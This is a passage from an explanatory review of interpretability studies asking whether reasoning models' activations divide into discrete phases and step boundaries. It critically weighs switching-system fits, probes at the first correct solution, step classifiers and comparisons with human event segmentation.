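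The evidence that phases persist is better. On school mathematics problems that both versions of a model solved, with the number of regimes fixed at five, the average phase was longer in the reasoning version. It lasted 8.7 sentences rather than 2.9 in the 14B model, and 4.7 rather than 2.2 in the 1.5B model. The encoder might have caused this by making the representations of neighbouring sentences more similar, so Harrasse and colleagues retrained it on random pairs of sentences from the same trace. The reasoning models were still more likely to stay in the same regime from one sentence to the next, across all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. Something in their activations seems to change more slowly from sentence to sentence.

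It is less clear what the regimes capture. For the three smaller pairs, the table uses the final layer, where, according to Harrasse and colleagues, activations mostly reflect the coming token, which at the end of a sentence is the first word of the next one. The regimes could partly be sorting sentences by whether the next one starts with "Wait", "So" or "Now", much as ReasonOps does from the text. Averages that include a middle layer look similar, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

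The researchers also had a language model label each sentence by its function. In the 1.5B reasoning model, one regime contains 78% of the sentences that express uncertainty and 68% of those that check earlier work. How much these figures mean depends on what share of all sentences falls in that regime. Planning sentences are spread over several regimes, although they were among the most influential in the resampling experiments on mathematics.

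*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) makes a similar comparison on one mathematical trace by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It groups activations into "macrostates" and compares them with an account of the trace that GPT-5.4 wrote from the text alone. The macrostates and the account match phase by phase. However, one trace is weak evidence, and the match could also mean that the macrostates follow the trace's wording.

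### Shuffling, swapping and transplanting

Harrasse and colleagues ran three further tests. In the first, they shuffled the sentences of each trace before fitting the system. These are the results for mathematical problems, where "gain" is the increase in R² over a plain linear system:

| Dataset and model | Gain, base | Gain, reasoning | Gain after shuffling, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 0.062 | 0.049 | −0.250 |
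| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 0.088 | 0.039 | −0.166 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 14B | 0.075 | 0.061 | −0.349 |
| MATH-500, Qwen 1.5B | 0.072 | 0.035 | −0.229 |
| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 0.116 | 0.042 | −0.233 |
| MATH-500, Qwen 14B | 0.068 | 0.064 | −0.220 |

Shuffling the sentences turned every gain into a loss, so the regimes depend on sentence order. But smooth drift also depends on order, and shuffling would destroy it too. The gains before shuffling test more directly whether regimes are needed, and they are small. They are also larger in the base model in all six rows, which weighs against the idea that reasoning training is what organises activations into regimes.

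In the second test, the researchers shuffled which regime each pair of A and b belonged to, and predictions became much worse. In the two-regime example, this would mean using the "calculating" values during a correction, which would give an error of 5 at every step. The test rules out regimes that are interchangeable. But the algorithm had assigned sentences to regimes because those values of A and b fitted them, so a swap was bound to make predictions worse. It would also do so in the smooth example, where no regimes exist, because the slope for high values would give bad predictions at the low end.

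In the third test, they tried to transplant the regimes into base models. Every 20 tokens, they identified which of the reasoning model's regimes the base model's activations most resembled, and which regime was most likely to come next. They then pushed the activations in the direction typical of that next regime. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Given eight new attempts with the intervention, the models solved between 22% and 60% of these problems, depending on the model and dataset.

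Part of this improvement probably comes from how Harrasse and colleagues picked the problems. Suppose the base model solves some problem 5% of the time. It has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, which would put the problem in the test set, and a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight new attempts without the intervention. They give the base score as zero "by construction" and don't report new attempts without the intervention or the effect of an equally strong push in a random direction. Even a real improvement would be weak evidence about boundaries, because they learned the regimes from the ends of sentences but intervened every 20 tokens, wherever that fell in a sentence.

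They also prove that if a system has more regimes than it needs, one regime can split into several copies with the same A and b. The copies predict exactly the same data, but every move between them counts as a switch. In the two-regime example, splitting one regime into two copies that alternate at random lowers the chance of staying from 0.8 to 0.6. BIC discourages such copies by penalising parameters, but fit alone can't show which boundaries are real.

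### Clusters that grow with the text

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe phases without using a switching system. They prompted three small chat models, split the responses into steps at explicit markers in the text, and summarised each step with 64 numbers. They grouped these summaries into five clusters and calculated how often one cluster followed another. The clusters appeared in a fairly consistent order across tasks, which Yu and colleagues interpret as meaningful phases of reasoning.

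The order may come from the way they calculated the summaries. For each step they took the matrix X of its token vectors and added XᵀX to a running total:

G(t) = G(t−1) + XᵀX

The 64 numbers are the largest eigenvalues of G(t), which measure how much the token vectors up to that point extend in their main directions. Adding XᵀX never makes any eigenvalue smaller, and the sum of all the eigenvalues equals the total squared length of those vectors. If every vector had a squared length of 1 and every step had 20 tokens, this sum would be 20 after the first step and 40 after the second, whatever the text was about. Clusters of these numbers will therefore tend to correspond to ranges of text length, and any document will move from one range to the next as it gets longer.

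Yu and colleagues check their clusters by showing that each has a typical position in the trace, but clusters based on length would pass that check too. Their descriptions of the clusters don't rule this out. For one model on questions about social situations, "answer synthesis" comes third on average and "scenario description" fourth, yet they describe the usual path as running from scenario to answer. Researchers also choose the number of phases. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) reuses the method, including the running total, with seven clusters.

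In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) also clustered hidden states by step and found that models with reasoning training looped back to earlier clusters especially often. Position alone can't explain these loops, because a trace never returns to an earlier position. A model that rechecks its work would be expected to produce them, but they could come from either a few discrete regimes or a smooth path that crosses the same region twice.

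### The case for continuous movement

In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete* (2026), Gupta and Kumar tested directly for discrete phases and concluded that they don't exist. They fitted switching systems to activations from layer 16 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 997 traces on MATH problems, and compared the resulting regimes with labelled phases of reasoning.

They measured the match with normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the regime determines the phase exactly and 0 if it gives no information about the phase. The score was at most 0.005 under all three experimental conditions and all the settings they tried. The regimes were instead associated with position in the trace and with types of token. Both associations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the reported test statistics grow with the amount of data, so they don't show how strong the associations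 are.

They also found that activations shift at the boundaries between labelled phases, by 0.29 standard deviations along the second principal component. If the values on each side follow bell curves of equal width, the two curves overlap by about 88%. Averaging over many boundaries can reveal such a small shift, but the shift would be nearly useless for finding a boundary in a single trace.

Another result weakens their conclusion. Gupta and Kumar found almost no correlation (−0.025) between how much the activations vary along a direction and how well that direction separates the phases. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, so it can discard the phase signal. Suppose the topic of the problem moves the activations by 10 units along one direction, while each change of phase moves them by 1 unit along another. Keeping only the first direction would remove the phase signal, even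 if the phases were sharply separated. The same problem affects the small shift at boundaries, which they measured along a principal component.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong et al., 2026) provides independent evidence that the signal exists. It found that hidden states differ between operations such as formulating a problem, breaking down a goal and making a deduction, most clearly in the middle layers. A method that uses labels can find low-variance directions that PCA would miss. Separable operations still needn't come in long phases, because a model could alternate between them from one sentence to the next.

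Failing to recover the labelled phases also doesn't rule out other kinds of regime in the activations. If a model had one regime for symbolic work and another for prose, and each occurred in the same proportion in every labelled phase, the mutual information would be zero even though the regimes were discrete. The result is strong evidence against the phases Gupta and Kumar labelled, at least in the directions they analysed, but weaker evidence against regimes in general.

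*Chaos in reason* (2026) explains sudden changes differently. It made tiny changes to the hidden states of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that the reasoning paths diverged, even though the model always chose the most likely token so that random sampling couldn't cause differences. Such a system can follow a single rule throughout and still go in very different directions after a small change. An abrupt change of approach in the text therefore doesn't by itself establish that the model has switched regimes.

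Trace length can confound studies that treat the trace as a continuous path. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* measures how direct a path is by dividing the distance between its ends by its total length. In the raw data, harder problems had less direct paths. But harder problems also have longer traces, and longer paths are less direct for purely geometrical reasons. After the researchers removed the effect of length, harder problems had *more* direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. Comparisons of regimes between base and reasoning models also need to account for length.

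### Why the two sides disagree

Harrasse and colleagues also studied the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used problems from MATH, so the conflict is sharper than the titles suggest. They report about five regimes for that model on those problems, with a 0.77 chance of staying in the same regime. The difference in findings must come mostly from the methods.

Gupta and Kumar used layer 16, the middle of the network, while Harrasse and colleagues used layers 22 and 31. The two studies probably also sampled different positions. Harrasse and colleagues read only the last token of each sentence, which is nearly always punctuation, and so removed most of the variation between token types. Gupta and Kumar's regimes followed token type, which suggests they read activations at many kinds of token. If nouns, numbers and full stops produce very different activations, a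 switching system will use its few regimes to separate them and have none left for slower changes. Reading only the last token of each sentence is a sensible way to avoid this, but it means a boundary can only fall between sentences.

The number and length of phases depend partly on how the activations are compressed. PCA keeps whatever varies most, which may be topic or token type. A contrastive encoder that learns from neighbouring sentences keeps whatever changes slowly, so it is more likely to produce long phases. When Harrasse and colleagues replaced their encoder with PCA, the regimes became more numerous and much shorter, although the difference between base and reasoning models remained. The encoder may preserve position in the trace especially well, because position changes more steadily than anything else, and none of Harrasse and colleagues' controls removes it. The regimes that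 Gupta and Kumar dismiss as positional could overlap with those that Harrasse and colleagues call stages of reasoning.

The two groups also define success differently. Harrasse and colleagues test whether regimes help to predict the next activations, while Gupta and Kumar test whether regimes match labelled phases, so both answers can be right. The smooth example passes the first test even though it has no regimes, and real regimes can fail the second if people label the wrong phases.

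A switching system can usefully summarize a trace whether or not the model's computation switches, so its practical success doesn't settle the question either. Harrasse and colleagues used regimes associated with failure, along with other scores, to discard unpromising partial traces, and beat a majority vote over full attempts in 11 of 12 settings. In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas monitors traces with a switching system that has three modes (Normal, Insight and Backtrack), and fits it to the scores of a process reward model without using activations.

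A fairer test would compare the switching system with a smooth nonlinear model of similar size on traces not used to fit either one, as Carson and Reisizadeh did with misinformation. It would also help to generate artificial paths with the same drift and noise as real ones but no regimes, and count the regimes the method finds in them. If it finds five there too, finding five in real traces is little evidence that reasoning has discrete phases.

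Researchers could also examine every token around a proposed switch. If there are two real regimes, predictions based on the old one should suddenly get worse within a few tokens, whereas with smooth drift the errors should grow gradually. Punctuation and stock words also cause sudden changes, so the test would have to include ordinary full stops and uses of "Wait" where the reasoning carries on as before.

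## Do activations mark boundaries beyond punctuation and wording?

Switching systems find boundaries by fitting a model of how activations move. A more direct approach is to measure how far the hidden state moves at each token and look for unusually large movements. If reasoning has natural steps, these movements should occur at the edges of steps and still stand out after researchers account for punctuation, position and wording.

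### Measuring the change at each token

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define the change at token *t* and layer *l* as

Δ(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

where h(t, l) is the hidden state and the bars mean straight-line distance. To test for boundaries, a researcher could calculate this for every token in a trace, mark the tokens where it peaks, and compare them with breaks that readers had marked without seeing the activations.

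However, a full stop can cause a peak by itself. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. One represents the line of reasoning, and the other is 3 at a full stop and 0 everywhere else. In the text "...four bits. There are 20. But the...", the second number rises to 3 at both full stops, although the reasoning changes direction only at "But".

| Token | Reasoning | Full stop | Change from previous token |
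|---|---|---|---|
| "bits" | 0 | 0 | – |
| "." | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "There" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "are" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "20" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "." | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "But" | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| "the" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both sentence endings produce a large peak, and the real change of direction adds only 0.2 to the second, so a little noise would make the two peaks indistinguishable. Comparing activations on the words just before and after each full stop works better here. The distance is 0 for the first ending and 1 for the second. But in a real model, that distance would also include the difference between the two words.

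Real models have signals like the one in the third column. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine SmolLM2, a small open model. One of the autoencoder's features fires on full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences, and another fires on a wider range of sentence-boundary marks.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Microscope* that punctuation and other minor tokens carry a surprising amount of information about the surrounding text. Removing these tokens, especially articles and commas, made models worse at answering questions.

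*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests where models hold this information by copying hidden states from one prompt into another and checking whether the output follows the copied material. Copying the whole first sentence worked well in early layers and much less well in later ones. In GPT-2, copying only the sentence's full stop worked best at layer 4, the same layer where the effect of copying the whole sentence stopped falling. This fits the suggestion by Li and colleagues that models gather earlier information at punctuation. If so, a control that subtracts everything associated with full stops may also remove part of the signal of a real boundary.

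A safer test keeps the punctuation the same and varies the reasoning. The blank lines that Hwang and colleagues labelled would suit this well, because only about three in ten mark a change of thought. If hidden states changed more across the blank lines that mark a change of thought than across the others, the blank line itself couldn't explain the difference. Researchers could also match the two groups by position in the trace and by the first word of the next line. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

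Wording is harder to control for than punctuation. The activations depend only on the text, so whether a signal goes "beyond wording" depends on the method used to predict it from the text. A language model given the whole trace might predict a signal that a simple word count can't.

Furuya and Tanimura average the changes over the whole trace instead of looking for boundaries. They give more weight to the layers that transform each token most, and use the result to predict whether the answer is right. In reasoning models, correct traces tend to have larger changes, particularly in mathematics and science. They warn that too much smoothing can hide brief events such as backtracking, but their single average hides them too.

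The closest study to the direct test used ordinary prose. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) gave a language model stories that people had also read one word at a time. The model's hidden states followed a straighter path at the ends of sentences and changed more than usual just afterwards. Sentence endings helped explain the hidden states even after the researchers accounted for more gradual influences, such as how many grammatical relations were still open at each word.

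This is good evidence that sentence endings are visible in activations, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because a story has no calculation to finish or plan to abandon. Sentences in a written story also nearly always end with a punctuation mark, so it is hard to separate sentence endings from punctuation. One way to do so would be to give the model unpunctuated text. He and colleagues analysed a similar experiment with people, in which 50 listeners marked boundaries in recorded speech while looking at unpunctuated transcripts.

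### The first correct solution

*ROM* (March 2026, revised October) provides the best-controlled evidence from reasoning traces. It concerns one boundary, the point where a trace first reaches a correct solution. Reasoning models often continue past this point to check the answer or solve the problem again.

The researchers found the boundary by having GPT-4o split each trace into attempts, each ending in an explicit answer, and checking every answer against the known solution. People who reviewed 100 traces agreed with the automatic labels on the first correct attempt in 90 of them.

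The main probe compares the 20 tokens on each side of this boundary. It reads layer 32 of Qwen3-8B, and the researchers always tested it on traces that it had not seen in training. These are the results with all the controls:

| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Hidden states, after subtracting what position predicts | 86.4% |
| Hidden states, with position balanced between the two sides | 86.1% |
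| Hidden states, after subtracting what wording predicts | 84.6% |
| Single words and word pairs | 63.4% |
| Position only | 50.3% |
| Hidden states, using another trace's boundary | 48.5% |

For the last row, the researchers gave each trace a boundary position taken from a different trace. Accuracy fell to chance, so the probe isn't just detecting that one group of tokens comes slightly later than the other. But a borrowed boundary will usually fall mid-sentence, while a real one falls at the end of an attempt, so this control can't show that the end of the first correct solution differs from the end of any other attempt.

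Another comparison addresses that problem by using correct and incorrect attempts that end with similar phrases, such as "Therefore, the answer is". The researchers applied the same probe to the 20 tokens after each ending. Its average score, where 1 means "after the boundary", was 0.80 after first correct solutions and 0.36 after incorrect attempts. They then trained a new probe to tell the two kinds of ending apart. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct ending higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.87. A classifier that used only words scored 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

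That is strong evidence that the hidden states contain information that is missing from the nearby words. However, the sample has 696 correct endings and only 29 incorrect ones. In 11 traces, the model failed first and succeeded later, and the new probe still scored 0.85 on these. Comparing endings within the same trace controls for the problem and the writing style but not for position, since the failed attempt comes first.

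The wording control can also miss earlier cue words if it uses only each token and its neighbour. For example, the model might write "Let me verify this" and then 15 tokens of algebra. Nothing in the algebra's wording suggests checking, but the hidden states there can still reflect the word "verify", because attention carries information forward. The probe could then be detecting a cue word from several tokens earlier. The comparison of correct and incorrect endings makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because similar cue words probably follow both.

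Almost any event in a trace also creates a "before" and an "after" that a probe might detect. In the short trace about 66666, a probe could probably learn to tell accurately whether the number 19 had appeared yet. Its output would change abruptly at the right token, but that wouldn't show that the model's reasoning divides there. The ROM probe may similarly be detecting only that the model has a good answer, while the rest of the computation continues as before.

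So the result establishes only one special boundary, which the researchers chose in advance and trained the probe to detect using labelled examples. The traces also came from a different model, QwQ, so the hidden states show how Qwen3-8B processes the boundary in reasoning it did not generate.

### Using the boundary to stop early

The researchers also built a detector that reads hidden states as a model generates its own trace. When the detector's score passes 0.5, the system goes back to the nearest line break or sentence end, deletes what follows, and prompts the model for its final answer. Across five models and five benchmarks, this shortened responses by 45% on average. Accuracy was at least as high as without the detector in 22 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs.

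Where a trace stops clearly matters. Cutting traces at fixed or random points lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points, even though these cuts kept the same amount of reasoning and were followed by the same prompt for an answer.

Going back to the edge of a sentence matters much less. Without that stage, one model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 90.7% to 89.7%, well within the margin of error, and its responses were about 7% longer. For this purpose, cutting in the middle of a sentence seems to be nearly as good as cutting at the end.

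A detector can easily learn the wrong boundary. The first attempt was correct in 273 of the 284 training traces, so a detector could do well by detecting the start of a second attempt. The first version did this to some extent. Its scores predicted whether a token belonged to a second or later attempt with an AUROC of 0.78, even after the researchers removed the effect of position. Adding training examples in which a wrong attempt came before a right one reduced the AUROC to 0.53. On 15 traces where the model had corrected itself without prompting, the first version cut off 67% before the first correct solution, and the version trained with the added examples cut off 13%.

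The detector also needs a memory of earlier tokens. Replacing its recurrent part with a linear classifier lowered accuracy on the training tokens from 96.1% to 62.5%. The two sides of the boundary are easy to separate within 20 tokens of it, but much harder for a linear classifier to separate across a whole trace. The boundary is therefore less likely to divide two long stretches of clearly different activations.

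### Counting steps

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* studies ordinary steps, which occur several times in every solution. The researchers prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to start each step with "Step" and a number. They then trained classifiers to identify which step came next from the hidden state at the token just before each heading.

Classifiers recognised step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer. Step 5 was harder to recognise, with accuracy of 58% to 77% at the lowest layer, depending on the version of the model, and above 90% only after layer 6. Classifiers trained on one version also worked on the others, usually with more than 90% accuracy. The base model already has this structure, so it doesn't come from reasoning training.

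The researchers argue that the hidden states contain more than a signal that a heading is coming, because that signal would look the same before every heading. That is right, but the states could still contain a count of the headings. To write "Step 4", the model needs the last number it used, which it can read from the text. The headings that the researchers imposed therefore supply both the boundaries and the information that the classifiers detect.

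To check this, they gave the model a prompt that didn't mention formatting. It still wrote "Step" headings in 64.5% of its responses. In the others, they recorded activations at paragraph breaks, line breaks, sentence ends or list numbers. The original classifiers identified the position in these responses with at least 84% accuracy at their best layers, compared with 59% for classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

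The headings therefore probably don't explain everything. The model's activations apparently encode how far it has got, but they could do so without marking boundaries between steps. Suppose one number in the hidden state simply counts tokens, and every step is 20 tokens long. At the ends of the first four steps, that number would be 20, 40, 60 and 80. A classifier could separate these values perfectly, but it could do the same with 10, 30, 50 and 70, the values in the middle of the steps.

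One classifier reading per step can't show whether steps are real units or progress is gradual, but readings at every token would help. If steps are real units, the classifier's output should stay at "Step 2" for most of the second step and then switch quickly to "Step 3". If progress is gradual, its confidence in "Step 2" should fall steadily during the step.

The readings suggest that the model's state moves by unequal amounts between steps. In correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the cosine distance averaged 0.72 between the states before Step 1 and Step 2, but only 0.19 between the last two steps. A method that relied on equally large movements between steps would therefore tend to find the early steps and miss the late ones. The late movements also differ between right and wrong solutions. A classifier using them predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87, compared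 with about 0.63 for early steps.

### What becomes readable at a line break

A boundary might also show up as a change in what information the activations contain about later text. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Parascopes*. They took one token's activations at every layer, inserted them at a line break in an otherwise empty prompt, and let the model write from there. If the model wrote about the topic of the original text's next paragraph, the activations must have contained information about that topic.

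For the test of timing, they used Gemma-2-9B and text with two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They repeated the procedure for each token within ten places of the blank line between the paragraphs. Then they measured how similar the new text was to the second paragraph, on a scale where 1 means the same in meaning:

| Where the activations came from | Similarity to the second paragraph |
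|---|---|
| Before the blank line | 0.12 |
| The blank line | 0.48 |
| After the blank line | 0.65 |

These are averages over 20 pairs of topics. Gemma treats the full stop and the blank line as separate tokens, and the new topic became readable only at the blank line, so a full stop and a paragraph break can have quite different effects. This appears to be the kind of sharp boundary that the direct test is meant to detect.

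However, the method favours line breaks because it always inserts the activations at one, where the model would normally begin a new paragraph. Activations from the middle of a sentence will tend to make the model finish that sentence, even if they also contain some information about the next topic. A low score before the blank line could therefore mean that the information is present but hard to extract this way.

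Pochinkov and colleagues also replaced nearby tokens with a blank line to test whether the blank line itself caused the effect. When they put the blank line five tokens early, the similarity was 0.45, far above the usual 0.12 for that part of the text. So the blank line seems to create much of the effect even where the paragraph hasn't finished. The results varied a lot between tokens, and Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a blank line can sometimes trigger this kind of planning but doesn't generally do so.

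The result is suggestive at best for reasoning traces. A switch between unrelated topics is a much bigger break than most steps in a calculation, and Pochinkov and colleagues say their approach doesn't transfer cleanly to mathematics or code. They add that sentences may be a more natural unit than paragraphs, and that a plan may be spread across many tokens.

### Training at step ends

If step ends are special places in the activations, training that acts on them might work better than training that acts on random tokens. Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, compared the two. Yuan marked the paragraph breaks in 6,132 mathematical solutions with a special token and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them. Besides the usual training to predict the next token, some versions had an extra penalty that made the path of the hidden states straighter:

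penalty = 1 − cos(z₂ − z₁, z₃ − z₂)

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are hidden states at three positions, in order. The penalty is 0 when the second movement has the same direction as the first. Yuan then predicted the hidden state at the end of the next step by assuming the last movement would repeat. An error of 1 means the typical error is as large as the hidden state.

| Training | Error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
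| None | 0.955 | – |
| Next-token training only | 0.600 | 1.6 times |
| Penalty at random tokens | 0.226 | 4 times |
| Penalty at randomly chosen step ends | 0.010 | 96 times |
| Penalty at consecutive step ends | 0.006 | 168 times |

The test that produced the gap between 4 and 168 measures the error at the same positions where the best models had received the penalty. Yuan explains the gap by saying that training at step ends concentrates its effect on the tested positions by a factor of roughly 100. Marking every thirtieth token and then testing at those tokens might produce a similar improvement. Without that comparison, the gap is weak evidence that step ends were special before training.

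Accuracy on school mathematics is a more independent measure. The model with the penalty at consecutive step ends scored 73.0%, the same as with next-token training only, while the one with the penalty at random tokens scored 66.9%. Straightening the path seems to reduce accuracy when done at random tokens but not at step ends. This is mild evidence that step ends differ from arbitrary positions, although the paragraph breaks sometimes only separated lines of one equation.

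### Finding boundaries without labels

Most of these experiments start with boundaries that someone has already marked. A more demanding test would give an algorithm only the activations and see whether it finds the steps. No study found so far recovers the ordinary step boundaries of a reasoning trace this way.

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) present the most relevant method in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*. They trained small recurrent networks on strings of letters that contained a "word" such as ABCD among other letters. For each letter, they grouped every neuron's activity into a few levels, turning the hidden state into a short code. They then repeatedly merged codes that often occurred next to each other, much as byte-pair encoding merges pieces of text. The merged sequences matched the patterns in the strings, and strings with more levels of structure produced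 longer merged sequences.

This shows that activations can reveal units without labels when the units are exact and repeat often. Steps in a trace are rarely so regular. A model may write ABCD thousands of times, but it will hardly ever repeat a deduction with the same numbers.

For Llama 3, Wu and colleagues used a different method, because grouping every neuron separately would take too much computation in a large model. They recorded the hidden states as the model processed Jane Austen's *Emma*, learned 2,000 typical states for each layer, and matched each token to the most similar typical state. These states mostly reflect types of token. In early layers, for example, commas tend to share a state, as do adjectives. The researchers also divided the novel into sentences before giving it to the model, so the method could not detect where sentences end.

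A third experiment tested for a shared activation pattern in stories where someone visits a place, buys food, eats it and reacts. The pattern appeared at the ends of sentences in new stories of this kind but not in other stories. Both had full stops, so punctuation alone can't explain the difference. But this method did use labels, and it measured activations only at the ends of sentences.

Other methods that need no labels also fall short. Lee and colleagues find their spans from the wording, the phase models usually start from sentences, and the attention peaks at chunk starts are too frequent to mark steps. Yuan lists automatic boundary detection as future work. Wang and colleagues say a model built specifically to segment reasoning would be ideal, but they don't have one.

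Researchers may be able to adapt the merging method that Wu and colleagues used on small networks. They could first compress a reasoning model's activations to a few dozen numbers, as they do for phase models, and then merge codes that often occur together. If the resulting units ended more often at blank lines where the thought changes than at blank lines where it continues, that would be the first good evidence that activations mark ordinary steps.

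## Do internal units match the steps people see?

If a method found boundaries in a trace from activations alone, researchers would need people to mark the steps in the same trace, and a fair way to score the overlap, to tell whether those boundaries matched the steps people see.

### Scoring the overlap

For example, a trace of ten sentences has nine places where a boundary could fall. If a reader marks boundaries after sentences 2, 4 and 7, and the method puts them after 2, 5 and 7, two of the three boundaries in each set match, so the F1 score is 0.67. Three boundaries placed at random would match one of the reader's on average, for an F1 of about 0.33.

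The mark after sentence 5 is one sentence late, so the F1 rises to 1.0 if a miss of one sentence counts as a match. But eight of the nine places are within one sentence of one of the reader's marks, so a random mark would match 8 times in 9. The same tolerance is more reasonable in a longer trace. With 150 sentences and ten steps, a random mark would match less than one time in five.

F1 isn't the only measure. The Hamming distance is the share of possible boundaries on which two segmentations disagree, so lower is better. Krippendorff's alpha compares that disagreement with chance:

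α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the reader and the method disagree at two of the nine places, which is 0.22. Between them they make 6 "yes" and 12 "no" judgements, and two judgements drawn at random from these 18 would differ 47% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.22/0.47, or about 0.53. These are the scores for the method and for three ways of not trying:

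| Marks compared with the reader's | F1 | Hamming distance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2, 5 and 7 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Three at random (average) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| All nine places | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.42 |
| None | 0 | 0.33 | −0.13 |

Guessing gets a worse F1 than marking every place and a worse Hamming distance than marking nothing. Only alpha gives all three strategies a score near or below zero.

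### How far people agree with one another

An F1 of 0.67 might be poor, or it might be as good as a second reader would get. Psychologists who study event segmentation have looked at how well people agree on boundaries in films and stories. *Predictive Event Segmentation and Representation with Neural Networks* (Basgol, Ayhan and Ugur, 2022) reviews this work. In experiments published in 1973, Newtson asked people to divide a film into meaningful units, and they agreed substantially on where the units ended. People can also mark small or large events when told to, and the small ones nest inside the large ones.

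In event segmentation theory, the leading explanation, people keep a model of the current event in working memory and use it to predict what comes next. On a train, they expect someone to ask for their ticket, but they would be surprised if a waiter asked for it. When prediction error rises sharply, they replace the model and experience the change as a boundary. Models that take a larger error to replace last longer, which would explain the large events.

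Basgol and colleagues built a program on this principle. Its small neural networks predict the next moment of a video in which moving dots represent a person's joints, and it switches networks when the prediction error gets too high. The program's boundaries correlated with those people marked in the same video. So prediction error is enough to produce boundaries fairly similar to people's, though Basgol and colleagues also cite some studies that don't fit the theory.

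If the theory applies to reading a trace, people should tend to mark boundaries where the text surprises them. A reader who has accepted that the answer is 20 will be surprised by "Wait, the first digit is a 6". Low-confidence tokens would only roughly indicate these places, since some reflect a choice of wording that wouldn't surprise a reader. A switching system is closer to the theory than low-confidence tokens are.

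*Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (Michelmann, Norman and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's boundaries with people's. In the human data, 205 people listened to "Pieman", a seven-and-a-half-minute story, and pressed the space bar whenever one natural unit ended and another began. Each person marked between 3 and 86 boundaries, with an average of 26. The researchers averaged the button presses and kept the peaks, which gave 19 consensus boundaries.

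The researchers then asked GPT-3 to copy out the story and start a new line whenever an event ended. It produced 23 events, with a Hamming distance of 0.255 from the listeners' consensus. Only 2.4% of random shuffles came closer. Over six runs, GPT-3's average distance was 0.261, significantly lower than the listeners' average of 0.281. When the same people heard the story again, their average improved to 0.252, and GPT-3's 0.246 was no longer significantly lower.

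Michelmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 approximates the consensus better than individual people do, but their measure, Hamming distance, favours people who mark few boundaries. The published distances imply about 94 possible boundaries, so a listener who never pressed the button would have had a distance of 19/94, or 0.20, and beaten GPT-3. A listener who marked 86 boundaries would have had a distance of at least 0.71. GPT-3's advantage over individuals may therefore come mostly from marking a sensible number of boundaries. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 still agreed with the consensus more than chance would predict, finding about 9 of the 19 consensus boundaries instead of about 5, with an F1 of roughly 0.43.

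The experiment also tests only GPT-3's output. A model's ability to find events when asked doesn't show that its activations shift at those places, and it is even weaker evidence that a reasoning model's activations shift at the steps of its own trace.

The range from 3 to 86 in the story data suggests that people disagree a great deal about how large a unit should be unless someone tells them, which matters when asking people to mark steps in traces. The improvement on second hearing matters too, because a person who annotates a finished trace knows how it ends and can mark the exact sentence where a wrong turn began. The model had not yet generated the ending when it wrote that sentence, so the wrong turn might not show up in its activations until later.

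### Boundaries, functions and dependencies

Internal units could match the steps people see in three separate ways:

- **Boundaries:** the units begin and end where a reader would put the breaks.
- **Functions:** the activations distinguish planning, checking and other roles as a reader would.
- **Dependencies:** a step draws on the same earlier steps that a reader would say it follows from.

A model's internal units could match the steps people see in some ways but not others. In the short trace about 66666, the activations might mark everything after "Wait" as a correction, as a reader would, yet show no break between the parts of the correction. A reader would say that "The answer is 19." follows from adding 3 and 16, but the model's answer might already have been fixed before it wrote either number.

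*ReasoningFlow* provides the most detailed scheme for recording functions and dependencies. It divides a trace into spans that are usually sentences, but it splits a sentence whose clauses do different jobs, such as "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Each span gets one of 8 functions, and 14 types of link connect spans to earlier ones. Part of the short trace might look like this:

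| Span | Function | Links |
|---|---|---|
| "Each digit stands for four bits" | fact | none |
| "so the total is 5 × 4 = 20" | conclusion | inferred from the fact above |
| "6 in binary is 110" | fact | none |
| "So the leading digit needs only three bits" | reasoning | inferred from "6 in binary is 110" |
| "The answer is 19." | conclusion | inferred from the new bit counts; contradicts the total of 20 |

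Links can cross each other, which the trees of Rhetorical Structure Theory don't allow. Forcing the annotated traces into such trees would mean deleting about 43% of the links.

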